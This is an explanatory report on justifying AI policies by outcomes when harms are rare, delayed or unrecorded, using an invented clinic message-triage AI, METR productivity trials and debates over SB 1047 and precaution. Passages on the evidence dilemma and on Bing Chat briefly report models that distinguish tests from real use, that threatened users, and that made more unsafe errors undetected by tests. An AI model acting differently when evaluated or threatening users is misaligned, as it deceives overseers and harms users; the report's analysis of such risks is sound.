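# Choosing policies for AI systems by their consequences when outcomes are rare, delayed or unobservable

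## Justifying a policy by its outcomes, and three obstacles

People who build, run or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide in advance how those systems will behave and who may use them. A developer decides which requests a chatbot refuses. A regulator decides what a driverless-taxi company must show before it may carry passengers. Each of these decisions sets a policy, meaning a rule for what the AI system or the people around it should do in each kind of situation.

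The most natural way to defend a policy is to point to its results. This requires an outcome and a selection rule. An outcome here means the consequence that ultimately matters, such as deaths, rather than whatever is easy to measure, such as complaints. A selection rule is a rule for choosing among policies based on the evidence, such as "adopt whatever wins a randomised trial" or "withdraw any system that has killed someone". Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about which selection rule to use.

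Justifying a policy by its outcomes is not very hard when those outcomes are frequent, quick and visible. A company that rewords a button on its website knows within days whether more people click on it. Many of the outcomes people worry about most with AI are rare, delayed or never recorded, which makes it much less clear what it would mean to say that a policy works.

### One side of a comparison

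To say that a policy had an effect is to compare it with some other policy. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set this out in a notation that statisticians still use. Take a unit $u$ (a patient, say), a treatment $t$ and an alternative $c$. Write $Y_t(u)$ for the outcome the patient would have under $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ for the outcome the same patient would have under $c$. The effect of $t$ on that patient, relative to $c$, is

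$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. The other, the counterfactual outcome, is what would have happened under the policy that nobody followed. Holland called the impossibility of seeing both the "fundamental problem of causal inference". In daily life people get round it by making assumptions. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland points out that this assumption would be doubtful if the lamp had been going on and off by itself all evening. It is similarly doubtful that a patient would have stayed the same without treatment, since many patients get better or worse whatever anyone does.

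Random assignment supplies the missing side of the comparison, but only on average. Suppose a clinic tosses a coin for each patient and gives $t$ on heads and $c$ on tails. The coin is unrelated to anything about the patient, including how ill they are, so apart from luck the two groups contain the same mix of people. The average outcome in the $c$ group can therefore stand in for the average the $t$ group would have had under $c$. The average of the individual effects equals the difference between the average outcomes under $t$ and under $c$, and both can be estimated from patients who were observed. Without the coin, the comparison easily goes wrong. If staff steer mild cases towards the new treatment, it can look good even if it has no effect. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, call this result remarkable for how little it assumes,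 but insist on its limits. In any single trial, chance can put more of the sickest patients in one group, though this error tends to shrink as the trial grows. The result also holds only for the people in the trial, and applying it to anyone else takes a further argument.

### Good decisions with bad results

A trial evaluates a rule by its results over many cases, but people easily slip into judging a single decision by its one result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Of eight students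 asked whether outcomes should count in such ratings, seven said no, yet those seven also showed the bias.

Participants' ratings of a decision also depended on what the rejected option would have produced. In a later experiment, they rated a man's choice of a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating was 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid out. Baron and Hershey used money here because in medicine the outcome of the rejected option is usually unknown.

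The original sample was small, but the finding has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, a much smaller share than among the students of 1988. Even they gave higher ratings after a success.

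Outcomes can still be evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey told their participants everything the physician knew, including the odds. Someone investigating a real accident seldom knows that much, so a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision and look into it. Outcomes can also correct beliefs about the odds, but only across a series of similar decisions. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing cards from a deck teaches something about its proportion of red cards only if the make-up of the deck isn't already known. A policy covers a series of decisions by definition, so outcomes are a suitable way to judge it if there are enough of them.

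In the case of the robotaxi company Cruise, one accident outweighed a good safety record. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, recount that a September 2023 report found that Cruise's cars in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than comparable human-driven taxis. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, took the cars off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo observe that the accident did not contradict the statistics. They are right about the accident rate, but the regulator has a possible defence. An accident that no human driver would have caused may reveal a fault in how the car makes decisions, and such a fault can matter before it shows up in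 the totals. This defence depends on the car's design, so it needs different support from an argument about accident rates.

### A clinic that screens its messages

From here on, this report uses an invented example to illustrate the methods. A network of clinics receives 1,000,000 messages a year from patients. An AI system reads them all and forwards 200,000 to doctors, who find that 900 of those are emergencies. The AI answers the other 800,000 itself, and no doctor reads them. Under the old process, 1 message in 100,000 ended in serious harm to the patient, or 10 a year. Before adopting the AI, the network ran a pilot on 20,000 messages and saw no serious harm. Effects on patients' health take a year to appear.

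The design is plausible. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology*, a study of messages to eye doctors in a Californian health system, proposes much the same division, with urgent complaints going to clinicians and routine queries to automated replies. The network wants to know whether its new policy is better for patients than the old one, but three obstacles make this hard to determine.

**Rare outcomes.** An outcome is rare when the cases anyone can feasibly observe will probably contain few or no instances of it. At the old rate of harm, a pilot of 20,000 messages would contain 0.2 serious harms on average, and about 82% of such pilots would contain none. If the AI caused serious harm at five times the old rate, about 37% would still contain none. The network's clean pilot therefore does little to distinguish a safe system from a rather dangerous one.

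An outcome is **delayed** when it arrives after someone has to choose. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper on systems that recommend content, formalizes this. If a system acts at time $\tau$ and the result takes a time $d$ to appear, the result can inform only choices made after $\tau + d$. For the clinics, $d$ is a year, so the AI handles another million messages before anyone can check how its policy affects health.

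**Unobservable outcomes.** Here neither waiting nor counting more cases is enough, and the reason can be any of three.

Some outcomes happen but nobody records them. The network knows of 900 emergencies because doctors read the messages that contained them. If the 800,000 unread messages contain another 100 emergencies, the AI catches 90% of all emergencies. If they contain another 900, it catches half. The network's records are consistent with both possibilities. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for cases like this, where the policy determines whose outcomes get recorded. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes (2026)* describes the same problem after cardiac arrest, where doctors' forecasts help determine which patients' recovery anyone can observe. In a simpler case, *Unseen Insights*, another analysis of messages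 to eye doctors, could not establish whether a message had led to an urgent visit, an ordinary appointment or just a reply, because nobody had linked the messages to charts or appointment records.

One remedy is to pay people to read every message. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three physicians independently label 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The physicians found hazards in 165 messages, including 10 of the 244 that at most one of thirteen screening tools had flagged. One workable screen caught 85.5% of the hazards, but it sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician, compared with 200 in the invented network. (The tools included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and the study left out purely administrative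 messages.) Even this study measured physicians' judgments of the messages and did not track what happened to the patients.

Other outcomes cannot be observed because they would have followed from the option not taken. Suppose the AI forwards a message about chest pain, a doctor calls the patient in, and the patient lives. The patient might have gone to hospital anyway, and better record-keeping would not help us find out. The problem is worse because people notice harms more than averted harms. When a patient comes to harm, there is an inquiry, and someone asks whether a doctor would have done better. When the AI averts a harm, nothing unusual seems to have happened. In Lehner and Yeo's worked example about cancer screening, there is an 80% probability that anyone notices a cancer missed because of the AI, but only a 1% probability that anyone notices a cancer found because of it. With these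 illustrative figures, using the AI more than doubles the benefit from the diagnoses themselves, yet the clinic that decides to use it ends up slightly worse off than before.

Some outcomes cannot be judged even with the full record. Suppose the AI advises a frail patient to stay at home, and the patient dies there some weeks later, without the hospital treatment that might have added time and would certainly have added distress. Competent doctors will disagree about whether that was a good result, and more data about the case may not resolve the disagreement. In the study by Basu and colleagues, the physicians did not always agree even on the far simpler question of whether a message contained a hazard, though their agreement was high (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce).

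### When the obstacles meet

Each obstacle has a standard remedy, but the remedies interfere with one another. The remedy for rare outcomes is to collect more cases. Suppose the network randomises every message for a year, half to the AI and half to the old process. At the old rate, the old process would lead to about 5 serious harms in its 500,000 messages. If the AI doubles the risk, its half would lead to about 10. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If the harms are independent, the AI's half would show no more harms than the other half in roughly one such trial out of eight, even though the AI is twice as dangerous. If the records include only half of the harms on each side, that rises to nearly one in four. The problem is worse still if the records include a smaller share of the harms on the AI's side, because that biases the trial in the AI's favour, whatever the trial's size.

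This is the largest trial the network could run in a year. Counting the effects on health takes another year after the last message, so the results come two years after the start. By then the network may well want a newer model, and the old trial will be of limited use in deciding whether to adopt it. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness (2026)* points out that a trial of earlier models yields little data on what happens when a better model is right in cases where they were wrong, and those cases are the reason for wanting the better model.

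People have defended five ways of choosing a policy despite these obstacles. Some hold that policies must rest on measured outcomes, so anyone without measurements should get them before relying on a policy. Others hold that some policies must come before the evidence, because the evidence would be the harm they are meant to prevent. A third group would argue from the system's design in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Decision theorists have proposed limiting regret across all the possibilities that nobody can rule out, where regret is the gap between what a choice achieved and what the best available choice would have achieved. Others would learn policies through trials small enough that a failure does little damage, and extend whatever works.

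## The view that policies must rest on measured outcomes

On the first view, anyone who wants to adopt a policy should be able to point to measurements, either of what the policy does or of the harm it would prevent. Someone who has no measurements should collect them. Medicine treats new drugs in roughly this way, and people who hold this view want the same discipline for AI systems and the laws that restrict them.

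### Evidence before restrictions

Much of the recent argument grew out of a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. In September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's signature, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" needs evidence of risk that meets a high standard. They noted that American and European rules single out models by the amount of computing used to train them, without solid evidence for the particular thresholds.

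Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. His position fits the view only partly, though, since he wrote in the same veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

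Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the additional risk from AI models compared with existing technologies such as search engines. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, and a search engine would have found the same instructions, the chatbot's marginal risk is small. Marginal risk relies on the same comparison of two outcomes that Holland describes. If the clinics' AI leads to 12 serious harms a year, compared with 10 under the old process, its marginal risk is 2 harms a year. If it leads to 8, the marginal risk is minus 2.

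The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the clinics' AI causes 10 serious harms a year, and each new version causes one more a year than the last. Every version looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but after ten versions the number of harms has doubled to 20.

Experts can often say what is likely to happen, but one reason to demand measurements is that experts are also often wrong, as the next part of this section illustrates. Another is that restrictions have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. If the clinic network rejects its AI because of a fault that someone has imagined, its staff will keep handling the 800,000 messages a year that the AI would have answered, and patients with urgent problems may wait longer.

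Speculative risks also have no natural limit. The measured rate of 10 serious harms a year limits how much anyone could gain by preventing harms of that kind. But someone who imagines a hidden fault that harms a thousand patients in one day can multiply even a small probability by that large number and conclude that almost any restriction is worthwhile. An opponent can do the same with patients who might die without the AI. Without measurements, it is hard to tell who is right.

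Arvind Narayanan, who co-signed the 2024 essay, made a related argument with Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a well-tested theory, or by appealing to personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no similar past events and no such theory for human extinction from AI, which leaves only judgment. They add that forecasters can't earn trust through their track records, because a good record on common events is little evidence of skill at predicting very rare ones. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

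I find this persuasive as a reason to distrust the numbers, but it does not show that the risk is low.

 A government that ignores an unreliable probability still ends up acting as if the risk were small.

The strictness of the view depends on what counts as evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, holds a strict version. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which criticises such demands for evidence as likely to cause delay, quotes him as saying that regulators should leave the existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses a broader standard, counting modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms. This standard is easier to apply to new technologies, but it relies partly on theory. For example, a test can measure whether a model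 gives a volunteer useful help with a cyberattack, but estimating the number of real attacks from that result requires assumptions about who would use the help and who would stop them.

Ten months after the 2024 essay, its seventeen authors and three others focused more on how governments can produce the missing evidence. They recommended encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitoring harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, whom companies could ban for probing a model's safeguards. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. On this version of the view, governments have reason to adopt policies that generate evidence when it is lacking.

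### A trial that surprised the experts

A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows why people hold this view (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large software projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

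The order matters. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code. Fixing the tasks in advance avoids this. The quantity of interest was the percentage change in working time,

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

which the researchers estimated with an adjustment for how difficult the programmers had expected each task to be.

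The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had read a detailed description of the trial, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. After finishing, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Their forecasts of how long particular tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference that AI made. One plausible reason is that each of them did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

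A measurement can still miss the outcome that matters. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that developers using AI produced 30% more code, but with no statistically significant increase in completed software. Human review had become the bottleneck, with the average review taking about ten days instead of seven.

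METR's result was about the tools of early 2025, and selection effects made its attempt to update the result hard to interpret. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay probably made this worse. Random assignment still gave a fair comparison on the tasks that people submitted, but the tasks where AI helped most were disproportionately missing. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

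Asking people is easier, but the first trial gives us reason to distrust the answers. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement.

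Evidence from inside AI companies has similar problems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures measure different things, so the second does not refute the first, but only the second is much use for judging how fast AI is developing.

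METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot designed to avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI. Participants all worked on the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. Its baseline is an older model instead, and the baseline can shift in the same way in estimates of marginal risk.

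### Judging selection rules by their results

We can ask whether following the rule "adopt only what has done well in a trial" itself leads to good outcomes. The economist Charles Manski put this kind of question at the centre of a field called statistical treatment choice. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), he studied rules that use trial data to decide who gets which treatment, and judged each rule by the average welfare it would produce across all the samples the trial might have yielded.

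Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov turned this idea into a practical method, empirical welfare maximisation, in *Who Should Be Treated?* (2018). Suppose the clinics randomise $n$ messages between the AI and the old process. For message $i$, let $X_i$ be what the network knows in advance, such as the patient's age. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the message went to the AI and 0 otherwise, let $e(X_i)$ be the probability of its going to the AI, and let $Y_i$ be the outcome, with higher numbers better. A policy is a group $G$ of messages that the AI will answer, with the rest going to the old process. Its estimated welfare is

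$$\hat W(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{Y_i D_i}{e(X_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{X_i \in G\} + \frac{Y_i (1-D_i)}{1-e(X_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{X_i \notin G\}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula uses a message only if the trial sent it where the policy would have sent it. With a fair coin, about half the messages meet this condition, so each of those that do counts double. The method chooses the policy with the highest estimated welfare from a list the network drew up in advance.

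Kitagawa and Tetenov proved that the average shortfall from the best policy on the list is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the trial, provided that outcomes are bounded and the list is not too complex. Quadrupling the size of the trial therefore halves this limit. Complexity matters because a long enough list will include policies that fit chance results in one trial and do badly afterwards.

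This guarantee helps little when outcomes are rare. Suppose the network scores a serious harm as −1 and anything else as 0, and considers policies of the form "the AI answers patients under a certain age". With a million messages, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 1 in 1,000, so the guaranteed limit on the error, leaving aside constants, is a hundred times the old rate of serious harm. If the AI doubles the risk, the trial will contain about 15 serious harms, and the choice of age limit will depend on the ages of those patients.

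An organisation that runs many trials can also compare the rules it uses to act on them. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, did this at Netflix, which runs thousands of trials a year. Their question was what the total gain would have been if a given rule had decided every past trial. Let $O^i$ be the data from trial $i$, let $D(O^i)$ be the version of the product that rule $D$ would launch on seeing those data, and let $R_{ik}$ be the true average reward from version $k$. Over $N$ trials, the rule's score is

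$$\Gamma(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{i\,D(O^i)}.$$

The true rewards are unknown, and estimating them from the reward that each winning version showed in its own trial overstates the gains, because some versions win by luck. If two equally good versions are each measured with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, the one that comes out ahead will look better than it is by 0.56 on average. Averaging over a thousand such trials doesn't remove this bias, because the winner's error is positive on average in every trial. Rules that are especially prone to picking lucky versions can even rank first.

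Cross-validation corrects this by using different people to choose the winner and to score it. Chou and colleagues randomly split the participants in each trial into, say, ten parts. They apply the rule to nine parts, measure the chosen version's reward in the tenth, and repeat until they have used every part for scoring. Luck in the nine parts doesn't affect the results in the tenth. A small bias remains in the other direction, because a rule applied to only 90% of the data picks the best version slightly less often, but using more parts reduces this bias.

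They applied the method to 123 past trials. Netflix's existing rule launched the version with the largest statistically significant gain on an early measurement that stood in for the company's long-term goal. One alternative replaced that measurement with a new one. Another picked the winner by the new measurement but let a version qualify with a significant gain on either the old or the new one. This last rule scored far above the other alternative under naive scoring, but about the same under cross-validation. Both beat the existing rule, and Netflix adopted the either-or rule, with an estimated improvement of 33%.

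The p-values for that improvement were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Chou and colleagues recommended the change anyway, because the possible gain was large and switching was easy. That seems sensible, but it means that their standard of proof for choosing a rule depended on a judgment about benefits and drawbacks, which would be much harder to make about a law.

The method also needs many past trials in which the outcome was common enough to measure. Suppose the clinic network had run 123 pilots of 20,000 messages each. At the old rate of harm, the pilots would have included about 25 serious harms in total, and about 100 of the pilots would have had none. Scores based on so few harms could not reliably distinguish a cautious rule from a reckless one.

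### Whether it will work here

Chou and colleagues picked their 123 trials because the trials resembled those Netflix expected to run next, but their method cannot check that resemblance. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), argue that this is a general weakness of relying on trials. To get from "it worked there" to "it will work here", we need to know that whatever made the policy work there is also present here.

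Their examples include class sizes. A large randomised trial in Tennessee found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the state, with disappointing results. It had to hire many teachers quickly, some of them underqualified, and schools took over rooms that they had been using for other purposes. Cartwright and Hardie call the things a policy needs in order to work its support factors. In a simplified version of their formula, the outcome for person $u$ is

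$$Y(u) = a + b(u)\,x(u) + z(u),$$

where $x(u)$ is 1 if the person gets the policy and 0 if not, $b(u)$ reflects the support factors, and $z(u)$ covers everything else. A randomised trial estimates the average of $b(u)$ among its participants. In another place, that average could be zero or negative. For the clinics, one support factor is how quickly doctors read the messages that the AI forwards. A trial at a clinic where they reply within the hour says little about one where they reply the next day.

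METR's first trial has the same limitation, and Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to smaller projects or unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between groups of programmers as much as effects vary between trials in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could plausibly show anything from a 55% reduction in working time to a 193% increase. The assumption is borrowed from other fields, but one trial of 16 people can't rule it out.

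Someone who believes in measured outcomes could reply that more trials are needed. Trials at several clinics would show whether an effect differs between them, and might also show which support factors matter, but they work much better for common outcomes than for serious harm, which is rare. A network could find out within weeks whether the AI shortens waiting times at each of its clinics. But if the million messages came from ten clinics of equal size, each clinic would see about one serious harm a year under the old process, and a one-year trial at a single clinic could not detect whether the AI had doubled that rate.

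## The view that some policies must come before the evidence

More trials do not help if the event they would have to record is the disaster that the policy is meant to prevent. A rule that restricts a system only after it has caused a disaster cannot prevent the first one. It might prevent a second, if anyone is still able to apply the rule. People who hold this view conclude that for the worst harms, some policies have to rest on weaker evidence than a record of past harm.

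Suppose the clinics' AI has a hidden fault that will one day make it give dangerous advice to a thousand patients. Ten years of messages at the old rate would include about 100 serious harms, and those records might contain no sign of the fault. A regulator who judged the AI by its record would approve it every year until that day, and withdrawing it afterwards would not help those patients.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth launch in 1986. The successes made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings, but they were weak evidence of safety. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each launch would have had about a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. The warnings were also evidence, and they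 didn't depend on a previous explosion. So the disagreement is partly about which kinds of evidence should count, not only about whether to act without any.

### Evidence other than past harm

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, accepts historical cases, simulations and tests as evidence. It points out that we can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what a more capable AI model will do. Simulation is more convincing on narrower questions. If a model can break into a realistic copy of a company's network, that is good evidence that it could break into a real one.

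One of the report's historical cases is internet security. A 1976 article on computer security counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems safer. Policymakers mostly responded to incidents one at a time. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. The underlying weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to remove as the internet grew into a commercial network. In cases like this, waiting for evidence can mean getting it after the time when it would have been most useful.

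In the report's three main histories, which include tobacco and fossil fuels, early warnings turned out to be right. These cases show that ignoring a warning can lead to serious harm. To learn how often acting on one is worthwhile, we would also need a list of warnings that turned out to be wrong.

### Which risks the evidence leaves out

Casper and colleagues begin their main argument by claiming that the evidence about AI is not a fair sample of its effects. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft worked to fix the behaviour but never published a report on what had caused it, so outside researchers could learn little from the incident.

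Another reason is that some effects are easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily notice when a language model insults a demographic group and train it to stop, but the same model may go on making subtler associations that are harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests designed to measure whether models are harmless mostly reflected how capable the models were.

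A record of past harms also leaves out any harm that would be the first of its kind. Finally, much of the research depends on companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. They also object that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 essay by Bommasani and colleagues had industry ties that the essay did not list. It later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing, but didn't say which.

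The next step in the argument is that when governments demand strong evidence before they act, they delay action much longer on risks that are hard to measure or that companies prefer not to discuss. If the gaps in the evidence were random, the demand would delay action on all risks about equally, but the gaps follow a pattern. Collecting more evidence of the same kind does not correct this. The clinic network, for example, hears about slow replies every day because patients complain, but it doesn't hear about emergencies among the 800,000 messages that no doctor reads. If it acts only on documented problems, it will keep speeding up its replies and never look for the emergencies.

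This is a strong argument that important evidence is missing, but a weaker one about what that evidence would show. Some of it would favour AI, since people rarely record the harms that an AI system averts. A researcher's ties to industry are a reason to check a finding, but they do not refute it. The natural conclusion is that governments should look for the missing evidence.

### The evidence dilemma

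*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed. The 2025 edition, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes, included a stronger warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible.

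The 2026 edition attributes the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders do not. Tests before release predict poorly what happens afterwards, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. If the clinics retrained their AI to be friendlier to patients, the usual tests might not detect an increase in such errors.

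The review does not recommend a solution, but it notes that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that generate evidence, including safety evaluations, disclosure requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. These measures are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

### Rules that produce information

The dilemma is less severe if governments can act in ways that also produce evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule that produces information.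 A government that already knew how dangerous each model was would have much less need to make developers assess them.

They apply this distinction to thresholds based on computing power, which Bommasani and colleagues had criticised for lacking solid evidence. A badly set threshold could keep a useful product off the market if it is used to prohibit releases, but would create only some unnecessary paperwork if it is used to require registration.

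Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for policies of this kind. Developers would register their most advanced models with a government body, report on internal risk assessments, and let independent assessors examine their systems. They would also document how to shut a model down and report serious incidents promptly. As of February 2025, by the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five. Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a national institute for AI safety or security. The United States also had an institute, but its measures on registration and computing power were only partial proposals. No country fully required independent risk assessments, and none had adopted the proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

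That last proposal, a duty to document risks, matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to write risks down, since the documents may help someone who sues them. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies about this, using the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault. If every developer has to keep such records and outsiders can compare them, a company with poor safety practices will look bad beside the others. The duty could therefore also make companies more careful.

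### How cheap disclosure is

Casper and colleagues say that these duties are generally far less burdensome than substantive rules, and that large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out even the most demanding of them. They give no cost figures, though their claim is easy to believe for a registration form. But promises from very large companies are weak evidence that a small one could afford an independent assessment. Thresholds based on computing power are a crude measure of danger, but they help here because they exempt most small developers.

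The argument also contains some tension. Documentation is supposed to make companies more careful because courts and the public can use it against them. If this works, the costs to a company include lawsuits and lost customers as well as staff time spent on paperwork. A company that has harmed people arguably ought to bear those costs, but they are not negligible, and they give companies a reason to avoid finding problems they would have to report.

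In the clinics, the details of a rule affect both what the regulator learns and how much the doctors must read. Suppose the regulator requires the network to report every missed emergency that it discovers. The network can comply by never reading the 800,000 messages that the AI answers, and the regulator learns nothing. Suppose instead that doctors must read a random 8,000 of those messages. If the AI misses 100 emergencies a year, the sample will contain about one on average, and if it misses 900, about nine. The regulator could usually tell these two cases apart easily, provided the doctors recognise the emergencies they read about. The doctors already read 200,000 messages a year, so this adds 4% to their reading. A rule that forbade the AI to answer anything without a doctor would add 800,000 messages, a hundred times as many.

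Some process rules are much more burdensome, especially if developers have to comply before they release a model. If the law requires an independent assessment before release and there are few qualified assessors, developers have to wait. During the wait, the requirement has the same effect as a ban, so it needs a similar justification.

### The precautionary principle

Information prevents a disaster only if someone acts on it, and registering a model does not by itself make it less dangerous. Supporters of this view therefore also need to explain when a suspicion justifies a restriction. The best-known answer is the precautionary principle, which has roots in German environmental policy of the 1970s.

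The principle has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, which appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form appears in a 1998 statement by environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity. Both forms leave a lot unspecified, including how plausible a threat has to be, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes.

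Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form of the principle as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. He suggests applying it by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Casper and colleagues also think disclosure should need less evidence than controls, but they would require disclosure before there is evidence of any particular risk.

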